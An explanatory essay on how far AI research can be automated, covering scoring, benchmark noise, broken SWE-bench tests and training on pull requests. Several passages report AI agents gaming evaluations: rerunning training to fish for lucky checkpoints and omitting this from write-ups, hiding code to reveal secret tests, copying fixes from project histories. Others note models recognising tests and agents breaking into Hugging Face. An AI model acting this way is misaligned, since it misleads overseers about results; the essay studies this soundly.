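Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that AI will take over measurable work before unmeasurable work, however complex or prestigious it is. On this view, AI will take over the tasks that can be scored first, even within a single job. The tasks in Epoch AI's six phases of AI research suggest the following division, although Epoch AI did not sort the phases by whether they can be scored.

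| Phase | Automatic measure | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Build | For most tasks | Tests and timings for code; for a dataset, the score of a small model trained on it |
| Run | For most tasks | Loss during training, share of chips in use, time to recover from a fault, response time for users |
| Analyze | For some tasks | Whether a rerun gives the published result, but not whether an explanation of the result is right |
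| Design | Only afterwards | An idea gets a score once somebody has built and run it |
| Decide | None | The lab doesn't find out what the projects it rejected would have achieved |
| Communicate | None | Colleagues have to judge whether a report is clear and useful |

AI agents have improved quickly at the measurable part of analysis. In the CORE-Bench benchmark, an agent receives the code and data of a published paper and must reproduce the results. According to Anthropic, the success rate was about 20% in 2024, and the benchmark was nearly solved fifteen months later.

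Automatic scores also exist outside AI research. An online shop can measure within hours which of two advertisements sells more, and AlphaEvolve has succeeded in pure mathematics and data centre scheduling. Automatic scores are a good reason to expect the Build and Run phases to be automated before most legal work or teaching, but a much weaker reason to expect AI research to be automated before mathematics or ordinary programming, where a computer can often check a proof or run the tests in seconds.

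Labs can try to use hindsight to create a signal for decisions. Anthropic collected 129 moments from research sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Suggestions from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, were rated better in 51% of the comparisons, and those from Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 were rated better in 64%. But Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher chose badly. In another 127 cases, where the researcher's choice was strong, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. The signal is also a model's judgment, not the result of running both options, and it covers the next step in a session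 that lasts hours, not a choice between projects that would each take months.

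## Does a better score mean better research?

An agent that searches for a higher score usually finds one, but the new method may be no better than the old one. This has four common causes. The score may be high by luck. The agent may have raised it by reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The method may help small models but not large ones. Or the score may leave out what the researchers want to know, because nobody has found a way to measure it.

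### Luck between runs

Two training runs of the same program rarely end with the same score, because training usually starts from random numbers and goes through the data in a random order. Suppose that scores on a benchmark vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and that a new method truly adds 0.2 points. A team runs the old and the new method n times each and compares the averages. The typical error in that comparison is

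standard error = 0.5 × √(2/n)

With one run of each method, the standard error is 0.71 points, more than three times the gain the team is looking for. Researchers often want a gain of at least two standard errors before they believe it, so the standard error would have to fall to 0.1, which takes 50 runs of each method. Even then, the measured gain will fall short of two standard errors about half the time, because chance can lower it as well as raise it. To detect the gain four times out of five, the team needs about 100 runs of each.

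At 25 cents per five-minute run, comparing two methods with 50 runs each costs $25. If a run costs $10,000, the same comparison costs $1 million, and a team may decide to trust a single run of each method.

Luck distorts results more when someone keeps only the best one. The highest of 20 runs of a useless method will be about 0.9 points above that method's average, more than four times the gain from the method that works. If the team runs the working method only once, the best of the 20 useless runs will beat it about nine times in ten. The team can correct for this by running the winner again several times and ignoring the score that made it the winner. Mathematics doesn't have this problem, because a program that checks a proof gives the same result every time.

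### What the agents did in InnovationEval

Owen and Bye found agents exploiting this kind of luck in InnovationEval, the test that gave each agent 3,000 chip-hours to match a training technique from a recent human paper. In that technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's agent achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. The final figure is 15%, after adjusting for slower training and counting only the part of the method that fell within the task.

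When progress stalled, both Sol and Claude Fable 5 repeated nearly identical training runs, which made it more likely that one would score well by chance. Their transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of a model saved during training). Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also made the methods sound newer than they were. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, though they can't tell how deliberate it was.

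Of the newer models that probably knew the SDPO paper, GPT-6 Astra got the highest score. It did this by rebuilding part of SDPO, which its write-up did not mention. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 also fell short of the original score when it had the paper's text.

If misleading write-ups mean that a person has to check every result an agent reports, the lab saves less time than the agent's speed suggests, and the job is still some way from full automation.

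### A measurement that depends on cheating

Cheating can also make it hard to tell how capable a model is. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In one task, Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the contents of the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts such attempts.

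| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (the standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR says Sol's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggest that the model is not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, although METR says this did not change its conclusions. In its documentation for the model, quoted by R&D World, OpenAI also acknowledges cases of cheating and made-up research results.

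Reward hacking is a risk wherever a program assigns the score, including in ordinary programming. AI research may be more exposed than most work, because an agent that runs an experiment often has access to the machine and the code that score its work. If a trick earns a high score during reinforcement learning and nobody notices, training makes the model more likely to use it again.

### Gains that disappear in larger models

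Even a real gain, confirmed by many runs, may disappear in a larger model. Suppose a new method makes 3% fewer errors than the old one in a small test, but each tenfold increase in compute cuts the old method's errors by 10% and the new method's by only 9%. With these invented figures, the new method loses its lead somewhere between 100 and 1,000 times the original compute.

| Compute | Errors, old method | Errors, new method | Lead of the new method |
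|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 100.0 | 97.0 | 3.0% |
| 10× | 90.0 | 88.3 | 1.9% |
| 100× | 81.0 | 80.3 | 0.8% |
| 1,000× | 72.9 | 73.1 | −0.3% |
| 10,000× | 65.6 | 66.5 | −1.4% |

A careful team would test the first three sizes and see the lead shrink. But this takes 111 times as much compute as the small test alone, and a lead of 0.8% is hard to distinguish from the variation between runs.

The benchmark *MLS-Bench* tests for this problem directly. In each of its 140 tasks, an agent has to improve one part of a machine learning system and show that the improvement holds in other settings and at other scales. Agents were far from reliably beating human-designed methods, and tuning existing methods was easier for them than inventing new ones.

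Agents may get better at predicting results at larger scale. Stash's *Trend 6 — RSI for ML research itself*, a digest of conference papers, mentions a system using GPT-5 that looked for scaling laws, formulas that predict a large model's results from those of small ones. Its formulas reportedly fitted better than those of human experts on seven of eight tasks. The digest is a second-hand source, though, and a formula that works for familiar methods may not work for a new one.

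### Research questions without a score

Many research questions have no score to raise. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on two such questions. Each was the central question of a paper that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One was how a language model's personas are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect changes to a model's input tables that make its answers unreliable.

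For each question, an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to run the language model, chips for experiments, and internet access. An author of the original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if it had been submitted to the conference. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

The reviewers rejected both papers, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled the engineering. They fixed crashing servers, ran hundreds of experiments, and resolved every technical fault except a bug in the software that ran them. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a survey beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors.

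The agents' first ideas resembled the human researchers', but the agents dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent discarded six approaches in 14 hours, with 110 hours left, then argued that the kind of detector it was looking for could not exist. Its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

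A separate AI reviewer read the drafts over about fifteen rounds and never recommended acceptance. It pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started again with a new approach. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Unlike Owen and Bye, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. Their agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and reported negative results. This may be because the agents had no benchmark score to raise, though the models and instructions were also different.

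The reviewers may have been biased, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and each had spent months on an answer of their own. The core team also says that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two of them say they would like future test teams to include people who disagree with them. In case their own set-up was at fault, the researchers also gave the second question to GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's software. Sol found more realistic data but again ran experiments that were too small, and it used up its $3,000 in just over two days.

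Bias probably can't explain marks this low, but the sample of only two questions is a serious limitation. If agents could answer one in five questions of this kind, they would still fail both 64% of the time. The agents also had to write a paper whether or not they had found anything.

Some of the faults appear in other tests. Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *InnovatorBench* that agents using earlier models, including GPT-5, were impatient and managed their resources badly on long research tasks. Newer models still have trouble with some real work. Epoch AI tested six models on its own tasks for a November 2026 report, listed in its *Publications*. None met the standard it expects of employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of capabilities.

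Many researchers expect the step from engineering to research to be short. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 17 described AI getting very good at coding and then becoming capable of research. One said that a model that is really good at coding is already almost capable of research. The shadow evaluations suggest a larger gap, at least for the models of mid-2026, because the agents could do all the coding but could not answer the questions.

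### A machine-written paper that passed review

The AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI, seems to be a counterexample. In 2025 its second version generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote papers. The developers submitted three of these papers to a workshop at ICLR, another leading AI conference, where the reviewers did not know who had written each paper. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand. Kirgis and colleagues also mention Zochi, a system whose paper got into the main proceedings of a language research conference, although people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

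These papers show that AI systems could already produce work that passed as acceptable research in 2025, but they give less evidence of how often this happens. Peer review is also noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, in 2014 and again in 2021, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. If a weak paper has a 20% chance of acceptance, someone who submits three has a 49% chance of getting at least one accepted, and someone who submits twenty has a 99% chance. The AI Scientist's developers disclosed all three of their submissions, but others might report only their successes.

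Workshop acceptance is also a lower bar than the one in the shadow evaluations, where reviewers knew the question well and compared the work with a strong conference paper.

### Can a model learn research taste?

The agents in the shadow evaluations lacked research taste. People acquire it by seeing many ideas succeed or fail. A model might acquire it the same way, if someone collects enough ideas with known results.

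In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models descriptions of two competing ideas from published papers, such as two ways to get past a chatbot's safeguards, and asked which had done better on most of the benchmarks. Without special training, leading models did no better than chance. After training on 6,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 chose correctly in 77% of 1,585 new pairs. Each new pair had at least one idea from after the model's training data ended. The system also read related older papers before it answered.

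On a harder set of 45 pairs, the system was right about 29 (64.4%) and a majority vote of five human experts was right about 22 (48.9%). When Wen and colleagues picked the best expert on each topic after seeing the results, that group got 27, two fewer than the system. On unpublished ideas, the system was right 63.6% of the time.

Training on recorded results can also work for a small model. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) trained one on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. It chose the better idea 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, a far more capable model overall. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) trained a model on citations instead of benchmark results, and found that its judgement generalised to later years and to fields it had not trained on.

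This is the best reply to the view that taste will keep people in charge of research for a long time. It suggests that taste is partly skill at prediction, which models can learn from enough examples with known outcomes. An untrained model's poor judgement is therefore weak evidence about what a trained one could do.

But choosing between two finished ideas is easier than noticing that a project has gone wrong or thinking of a new idea. The training examples also have the same faults as the scores they come from. A leaderboard records what worked on one benchmark, often in small models, and citations partly measure popularity. The predictor can also learn to hack its reward. When Mule and colleagues first tried to use only reinforcement learning to train theirs to explain its choices, it did this repeatedly, so they had to give it worked examples first.

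If the verdicts of the AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations were reliable, developers could also use them as a score in reinforcement learning. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether they are reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right.

In Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), some OpenAI researchers say that their agents lack taste and produce poor work that needs close review. Another has no confidence that people will stay ahead in ideas for long.

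### Many cheap trials instead of good judgement

A lab may not need much taste if it can test nearly every idea. Suppose 1% of an agent's ideas work, and each of those adds 0.2 points to a score that varies by 0.5 points between runs, as before. The agent tests 1,000 ideas with 50 runs each and keeps those that beat the old method by two standard errors.

- Of the 10 ideas that work, about 5 pass.
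- Of the 990 that don't, about 23 pass by luck.

Most of the winners are therefore useless. But if the agent retests all 28 with fresh runs, about 2.5 good ideas and 0.5 useless ones should remain. At 25 cents a run, the whole search costs about $13,000, far less than a researcher's salary.

An expert whose ideas work 5% of the time would get a better start, since more than half of the first winners would be real. For small experiments, this advantage matters little because extra runs can make up for it. But at $10,000 a run, the same search would cost over $500 million. Taste is therefore most valuable where experiments are expensive, which includes most decisions about large training runs.

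The calculation also assumes that the agent has 1,000 different ideas. Without variety, more trials mostly test the same few ideas again. In a small experiment in *RL Training for LLM Agents on Live Task Improvement Loops*, a model proposed changes to a program and received praise in its feedback for trying something new. By the hundredth step, only about 10% of its proposals were new. Stash summarises a similar result, in which two standard solutions made up 51 of 128 ideas at the start of reinforcement learning and 119 of 128 later on.

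How much this limits a frontier lab depends on how much of its progress comes from new ideas rather than many small improvements. AI as Normal Technology predicts rapid progress in making AI systems faster and more efficient, where success is easy to check, but says this is unlikely to lead to explosive progress overall. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research.

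### Capability work and safety work

If scores determine which tasks agents can do first, different parts of AI research may be automated at different times. Lermen (2026) argues in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* that automation will speed up research that makes models more capable (capability research) much more than research that tries to make them behave as people intend (alignment research). Code and mathematics can be checked with tests, but honesty and a willingness to accept correction are hard to define and even harder to score.

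A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. Lermen cites a study of Claude Mythos Preview in which Anthropic measured the model's internal activity and found signs that it recognised a test in 29% of transcripts, although it said so in only about 1%. Capability scores can be false too, as GPT-5.6 Sol's results show, but a developer can often expose cheating by setting a fresh task that the model then fails. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test may recognise the fresh test too, and pass it.

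Some alignment questions have no test yet because people disagree about the answer. For example, Lermen asks how a system should behave when the people it works for give conflicting instructions in a crisis, a question that more experiments won't settle.

But the division isn't complete. Anthropic's agents reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models after people wrote benchmarks for those behaviours, so agents can already do some safety work. Capability research also has questions without scores, such as which new design is worth a large training run. Agents will probably take over tuning and efficiency work first, then the parts of safety work with good benchmarks, while people continue to work on what the benchmarks should measure.

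OpenAI reports that the documented working weeks its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. The growth came from new hires and from researchers who moved from other work, and it sped up after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The increase therefore reflects a greater need for safety work, and doesn't by itself show that agents are worse at it than at other research.

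## Why did programming become the strongest skill of language models?

A large part of AI research is programming, so models that program well can already do much of it. People commonly give five explanations for why models became good at programming so early. Software developers have published an enormous amount of code along with its history. A computer can run and test code. Mistakes in code are easy to undo. People who build language models write programs all day and use their own tools to do it. Programmers were among the first customers willing to pay.

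Code has a published history, it can be tested, and mistakes in it can be undone. AI companies put so much effort into programming because their own developers use the models for it and customers pay for it.

### What a code repository contains

A repository holds a program's files and all their earlier versions. On GitHub, the best-known site for sharing code, a developer who wants to change a project opens a pull request, which contains the changed lines and often new tests and a link to the bug report. The project's maintainers discuss it, ask for corrections, and merge it into the program if they are satisfied. For *SWE-Universe* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues, most at Alibaba's AI group Qwen, collected about 33.3 million pull requests from the years 2021 to 2025.

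A model can learn from both finished programs and the public record of how people repaired them. Few other professions publish similar records. A contract may become public, but usually without the drafts, the lawyers' objections to each clause, or any note of which clauses later caused trouble.

Developers also write tests to check whether a change has broken something. AI companies can reuse these tests to produce the automatic scores they need for reinforcement learning.

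Being able to undo mistakes matters for training as well as for daily work. In reinforcement learning, every attempt at a task has to start from the same state. With code, this only takes a fresh copy of the repository. An agent that practised on real customers couldn't reset them, because a customer who had received one bad email would read the next one differently.

### From a fixed bug to a training task

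SymPy, a mathematics library, has a function that looks for numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user reported that it missed the answer x = 0 when a is a multiple of p, for example when a = 289, n = 5 and p = 17. A developer fixed the function in a pull request that included tests.

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, turned thousands of fixes like this one into a benchmark. The same steps produce tasks for training:

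1. Separate the pull request into the fix and the tests.
2. Restore the repository to the version before the fix, and delete the later history, which contains the answer.
3. Run the tests on the old version and on the fixed one. Keep the task only if at least one test fails before the fix and passes after it. Tests that pass both times are useful too, because they show whether a change has broken something else.
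4. Give the model the bug report and the old code, but hide the tests.
5. Let the model edit the files.
6. Run the tests on the result. The score is 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.

On a benchmark, the scores show how good the model is. In training, they serve as the reward for reinforcement learning.

Evaluators need to delete a project's later history because agents look for it. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* that Artificial Analysis dropped a related benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, after some models copied fixes from the projects' histories. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench tasks, it removes everything dated after the bug report and blocks internet access.

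### Hundreds of thousands of tasks

Jimenez and colleagues got 2,294 tasks from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 Python projects. Most pull requests fix no reported bug, contain no tests, or belong to a version that no longer installs. In *SWE-Next*, Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) also found that only a small fraction of real code changes give tasks that a computer can check.

Installing each old program with the right versions of everything it depends on used to be the slow part, but agents now do it. In SWE-Universe, an agent sets up the old version and writes a script that runs the tests. The script must fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code, and if it doesn't, the agent tries again. This checking and retrying raised the success rate on a set of trial projects from 82.6% to 94%. The system also rejects any script that only searches the files for the text of the fix without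 running the program.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues extracted 807,693 tasks, in many programming languages, from 33.3 million pull requests. Their yield of about one task per 41 pull requests is close to SWE-bench's, but they obtained around 350 times as many tasks. Other developers work on a smaller scale. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on the Chinese model of that name, describes more than 10,000 such tasks in nine languages.

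Real bugs appear only as fast as people write software, so developers also make artificial ones. *SWE-smith* (2025) uses programs and language models to insert bugs into working code. For one project, Flask, this produced 267 tasks, compared with 11 in SWE-bench. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) bases its artificial bugs on real fixes so that they look more like human mistakes.

### From 2% to saturation

In October 2023, the best model in the SWE-bench paper, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. It received files chosen by a keyword search and had to write its change without running anything, so it wasn't working as an agent. In the setting where it scored best, the search found at least one of the right files in only about 35% of tasks. When Claude 2 received exactly the files that needed changing, it still solved only 4.8%.

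In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 tasks that are easier to grade. Leading models solved 40 to 52% of these in early 2025, according to METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%. In April, one of the benchmark's creators called it saturated at 93.9%, in a forum thread titled *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. Part of the rise comes from the change of test, because the first score is from the full set of tasks and the later ones are from the selection.

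METR's time horizons show the same trend on other tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on 170 tasks that took between one second and 30 hours, and then gave the tasks to models. They describe the chance that a model completes a task as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If t = h, the chance is 50%. They found that models complete 80% of tasks only if the tasks are about five times shorter, which gives a β of about 0.86. OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes, would therefore complete 80% of 22-minute tasks but only about 12% of 18-hour tasks.

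The table adds later values from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026).

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |

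Kwa and colleagues found that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubled about every 207 days from 2019 to 2025. METR's January 2026 update found a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. METR changed its set of tasks between the first paper and the later updates, and a correction in March 2026 lowered some recent estimates by up to 20%. METR also considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length.

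These horizons are for software and research engineering, and they can be very different for other kinds of work. In another 2025 analysis, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, METR estimated that horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter.

### Tests that correct answers fail

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks from the benchmark that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers checked each task. They found that 59.4% of the tasks had faults in their tests or descriptions that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

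The SymPy task is one of these. The pull request fixed three bugs and the tests check all three, but the task description mentions only one, so a model that fixes only that bug fails. In another task, the tests load a function by the name `get_annotation`, which appears nowhere in the description.

The 59.4% is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. A score of 93.9% on the full benchmark leaves only about 30 tasks unsolved, so a model with that score must have passed at least 50 of the faulty ones. It may have guessed what the maintainers wanted, or it may have remembered the original fixes. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that a parameter missing from the task description might have been added around version 4.1 of the program.

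OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of these tasks were also broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Agents supervised by a researcher had found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers had found 249. Some tests were too strict, while others let incomplete fixes pass. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimated that 15 to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

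OpenAI attributes many of the faults to where the tasks came from. The people who wrote these bug reports and tests were working together and could ask each other what they meant. They wrote the tests to check one particular change, not to judge every possible solution.

So the later scores measure the remaining progress poorly. But the faults can't explain the rise from 2%, because overly strict tests lower scores, and models also improved on METR's tasks, which come from other sources.

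### What a broken test teaches

The same faults affect training. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined SWE-Gym, a public collection of training tasks. Models from two families looked for tests that were too strict. To confirm a fault, an agent had to write a reasonable fix that failed the test. Of the 2,001 tasks judged, 55% had at least one such test.

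In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those that the model never solved had a faulty test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Many developers drop the tasks that a model never solves, assuming they are too hard, but faulty tests do more harm in the tasks it sometimes solves, since reinforcement learning can't learn from attempts that all have the same score. In one such task, the bug report asked for a warning message without specifying its wording, while the hidden test required the exact sentence from the original project. All eight attempts added a warning. Two used that sentence and passed, and four others failed only because they worded it differently. Training on these scores teaches the model to reproduce the project's wording, which it can do best if it has memorised it.

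To measure the damage, Zhang and colleagues trained a small model three times on the original tasks and three times on the same number of checked tasks of similar difficulty.

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Checked tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% |

Training on the original tasks did not improve the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, but training on the checked tasks raised it by 2.4 points. Removing the tasks that were never solved did not give the same benefit as checking. The size of the effect is uncertain because the experiment used only one small model and three runs per set of tasks. Both benchmarks also contain faulty tests.

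In Zhang and colleagues' checked tasks, about a quarter of the changes that passed the tests were wrong, mostly because they broke something that no test covered. Agents can also pass by cheating, which the Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports happened in 28.6% of results on three benchmarks. After the team added checks on its tasks and on the agents' behaviour, that fell to 0.6%, and honest successes rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The team argues that writing a solution has become easier than checking one, and that developers will have to keep improving the checks as models improve.

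Automatic scores for programming are therefore easy to produce but often wrong. Models became good at programming anyway, which suggests that scores don't need to be perfect if there are enough of them.

### How much is due to the companies' effort

GitHub began charging for Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT was released. Anthropic publicly released its coding agent, Claude Code, in May 2025. When Anthropic announced a funding round in February 2026, it said Claude Code's annualised revenue was more than $2.5 billion, out of $14 billion for the whole company. Income on this scale pays for more training tasks and the engineers who build them.

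Engineers at AI companies also use the models they build. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by December 2025 the company's engineers did most of their work with AI through its coding agent, Codex. Its legal, finance and recruiting staff reached that point around April 2026. An engineer can often tell right away when the agent has made a mistake, and may know the people who can correct it.

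The effect of companies' effort is hard to separate from that of the properties of code, because companies had good reason to work on a skill that was easy to train. The timing is some evidence that the effort mattered. Public repositories, tests and version histories already existed in 2023, when Claude 2 solved 2% of the SWE-bench tasks. Most of the improvement came after companies began building agents and training them on large numbers of tasks, although models also improved generally.

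But how much the same effort yields depends on the material. The SWE-Universe agent turned 85% of the Python pull requests it tried into tasks, but only 58% of those in C and C++, where programs are often harder to install. Mathematics has far fewer paying customers than programming, but it also has answers that a computer can check, and models have become very good at it too. This suggests that checkable answers matter more than early sales.

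Companies can also give other work some of the properties of code. GLM-5's developers trained a model to make presentation slides by writing them as web pages, so that a program could display each page and check the layout. A program can check that the text fits on a slide but not whether the argument is convincing, so these checks cover only part of the job.

### What faster coding delivers

In July 2025, METR published a trial in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to cut the time by 24% and afterwards believed it had saved 20%.

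METR has since repeated the experiment with newer, much better tools. In February 2026 it estimated that developers from the first trial now finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and new participants 4% faster. Neither result rules out a small slowdown. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers left out tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI. AI probably helps most with those tasks, so the true gain may be larger.

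The measured effects are bigger when studies count activity. A study by He and colleagues found 2.09 times as many pull requests with AI. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

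Suppose that coding makes up a share c of the work behind a release, and AI makes it s times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. The whole release then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − c + c/s)

With s = 2.8 and a total gain of 1.3, c is about 0.36. Even infinitely fast coding would then make releases only about 1.6 times as fast. This is a rough illustration, because 180% is the top of the range and more activity may also mean smaller or worse changes.

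Some of the remaining time goes into review. METR asked four maintainers of three projects to look at 296 AI-written changes without telling them who wrote each one. They would have merged only about half of the changes that passed the SWE-bench tests. That figure is adjusted for inconsistency between reviewers, who accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had actually merged. The maintainers objected to poor style, damage to other code, and sometimes a failure to fix the bug. The newest model in the study was from September 2025, and the agents had no chance to revise their work, as a human developer would.

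### From coding to AI research

Coding skill applies directly to the Build phase of AI research and to much of the Run phase. Many of the tools are public, and one of them, the machine learning library scikit-learn, is among the twelve projects in SWE-bench.

However, a frontier lab's own code is mostly private. Kwa and colleagues tested agents on some of METR's internal tasks and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. Agents in an unfamiliar repository may therefore resemble skilled newcomers more than long-standing staff.

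A larger difficulty is that these training tasks start from a known answer. A bug can become a task once somebody has fixed it and written the tests, but an open research question has no known answer to check an agent's work against. Researchers can make a task from a published paper by hiding its result, as Owen and Bye did when they gave each agent 3,000 chip-hours to match one. At $3 per chip-hour, an attempt of that size costs $9,000. Eight attempts at each of 807,693 such tasks, as many as SWE-Universe contains, would cost about $58 billion, and nobody has that many suitable papers. Smaller experiments are much cheaper, but they train skills that agents already have.

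Success at coding is also weak evidence of ability in the rest of the job. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that current benchmarks mainly test software engineering and neglect how well AI can come up with research ideas and choose between them. In the shadow evaluations, the agents managed nearly all of the engineering but still produced papers that reviewers rejected. If coding and similar work take up 60% of a researcher's time, as one of Owen's interviewees estimated, the formula above shows that automating that work would make research at most 2.5 times faster, before counting any time spent waiting for experiments.

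Coding skill also helps AI do work outside AI research. More than a quarter of what OpenAI's business staff did with Codex was engineering or coding, so agents that program well also take on parts of office jobs. Ordinary software development benefits even more than AI research, because it has the same public record and tests but rarely waits for a training run. AI's coding skill is a good reason to expect it to take over the engineering in AI research before most office work, but not before other programming.

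## What do AI companies know about their own work that they lack for other jobs?

Chan and colleagues claim that AI companies have unmatched data on their own work and unmatched expertise in it. This is hard to check because Chan and colleagues cite no evidence for it and the companies keep most of the relevant records private.

AI companies have data from their own research, including code changes, experiment logs, discussions between colleagues, and transcripts of agents at work. A published paper usually describes the version of a method that worked, but the lab's logs also include the versions that failed. An agent could use those logs to avoid repeating the failures.

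The staff have the expertise to judge this material. A researcher who spots a mistake in an agent's experiment can tell the colleagues who build the agent about it that afternoon, and can write a test that would have caught it. Few of the staff could do the same for tax returns, so a company that wants its model to prepare them has to find accountants and trust their judgement.

### What can happen to one correction

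Suppose an agent reports that sparse attention makes a model much worse at finding a fact in a long document. A researcher reads the log and sees that the test program cut the documents short, while the score for standard attention came from an older test with complete documents. She tells the agent to test both models on complete documents, and sparse attention turns out to be almost as good.

The lab now has the agent's wrong conclusion, the researcher's correction, the right result and the files as they were before the mistake. It could use these records in several ways.

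| Use | What the lab would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Test task | Restore the old files, show a new model the misleading result and see whether it finds the fault | Confirmed for bugs in research experiments |
| Change to the tool | Make the test program give a warning when it shortens a document | Confirmed in general, but not for small fixes like this one |
| Training example | Train a model to make the correction itself, or reward attempts that reach the right result | Proposed |

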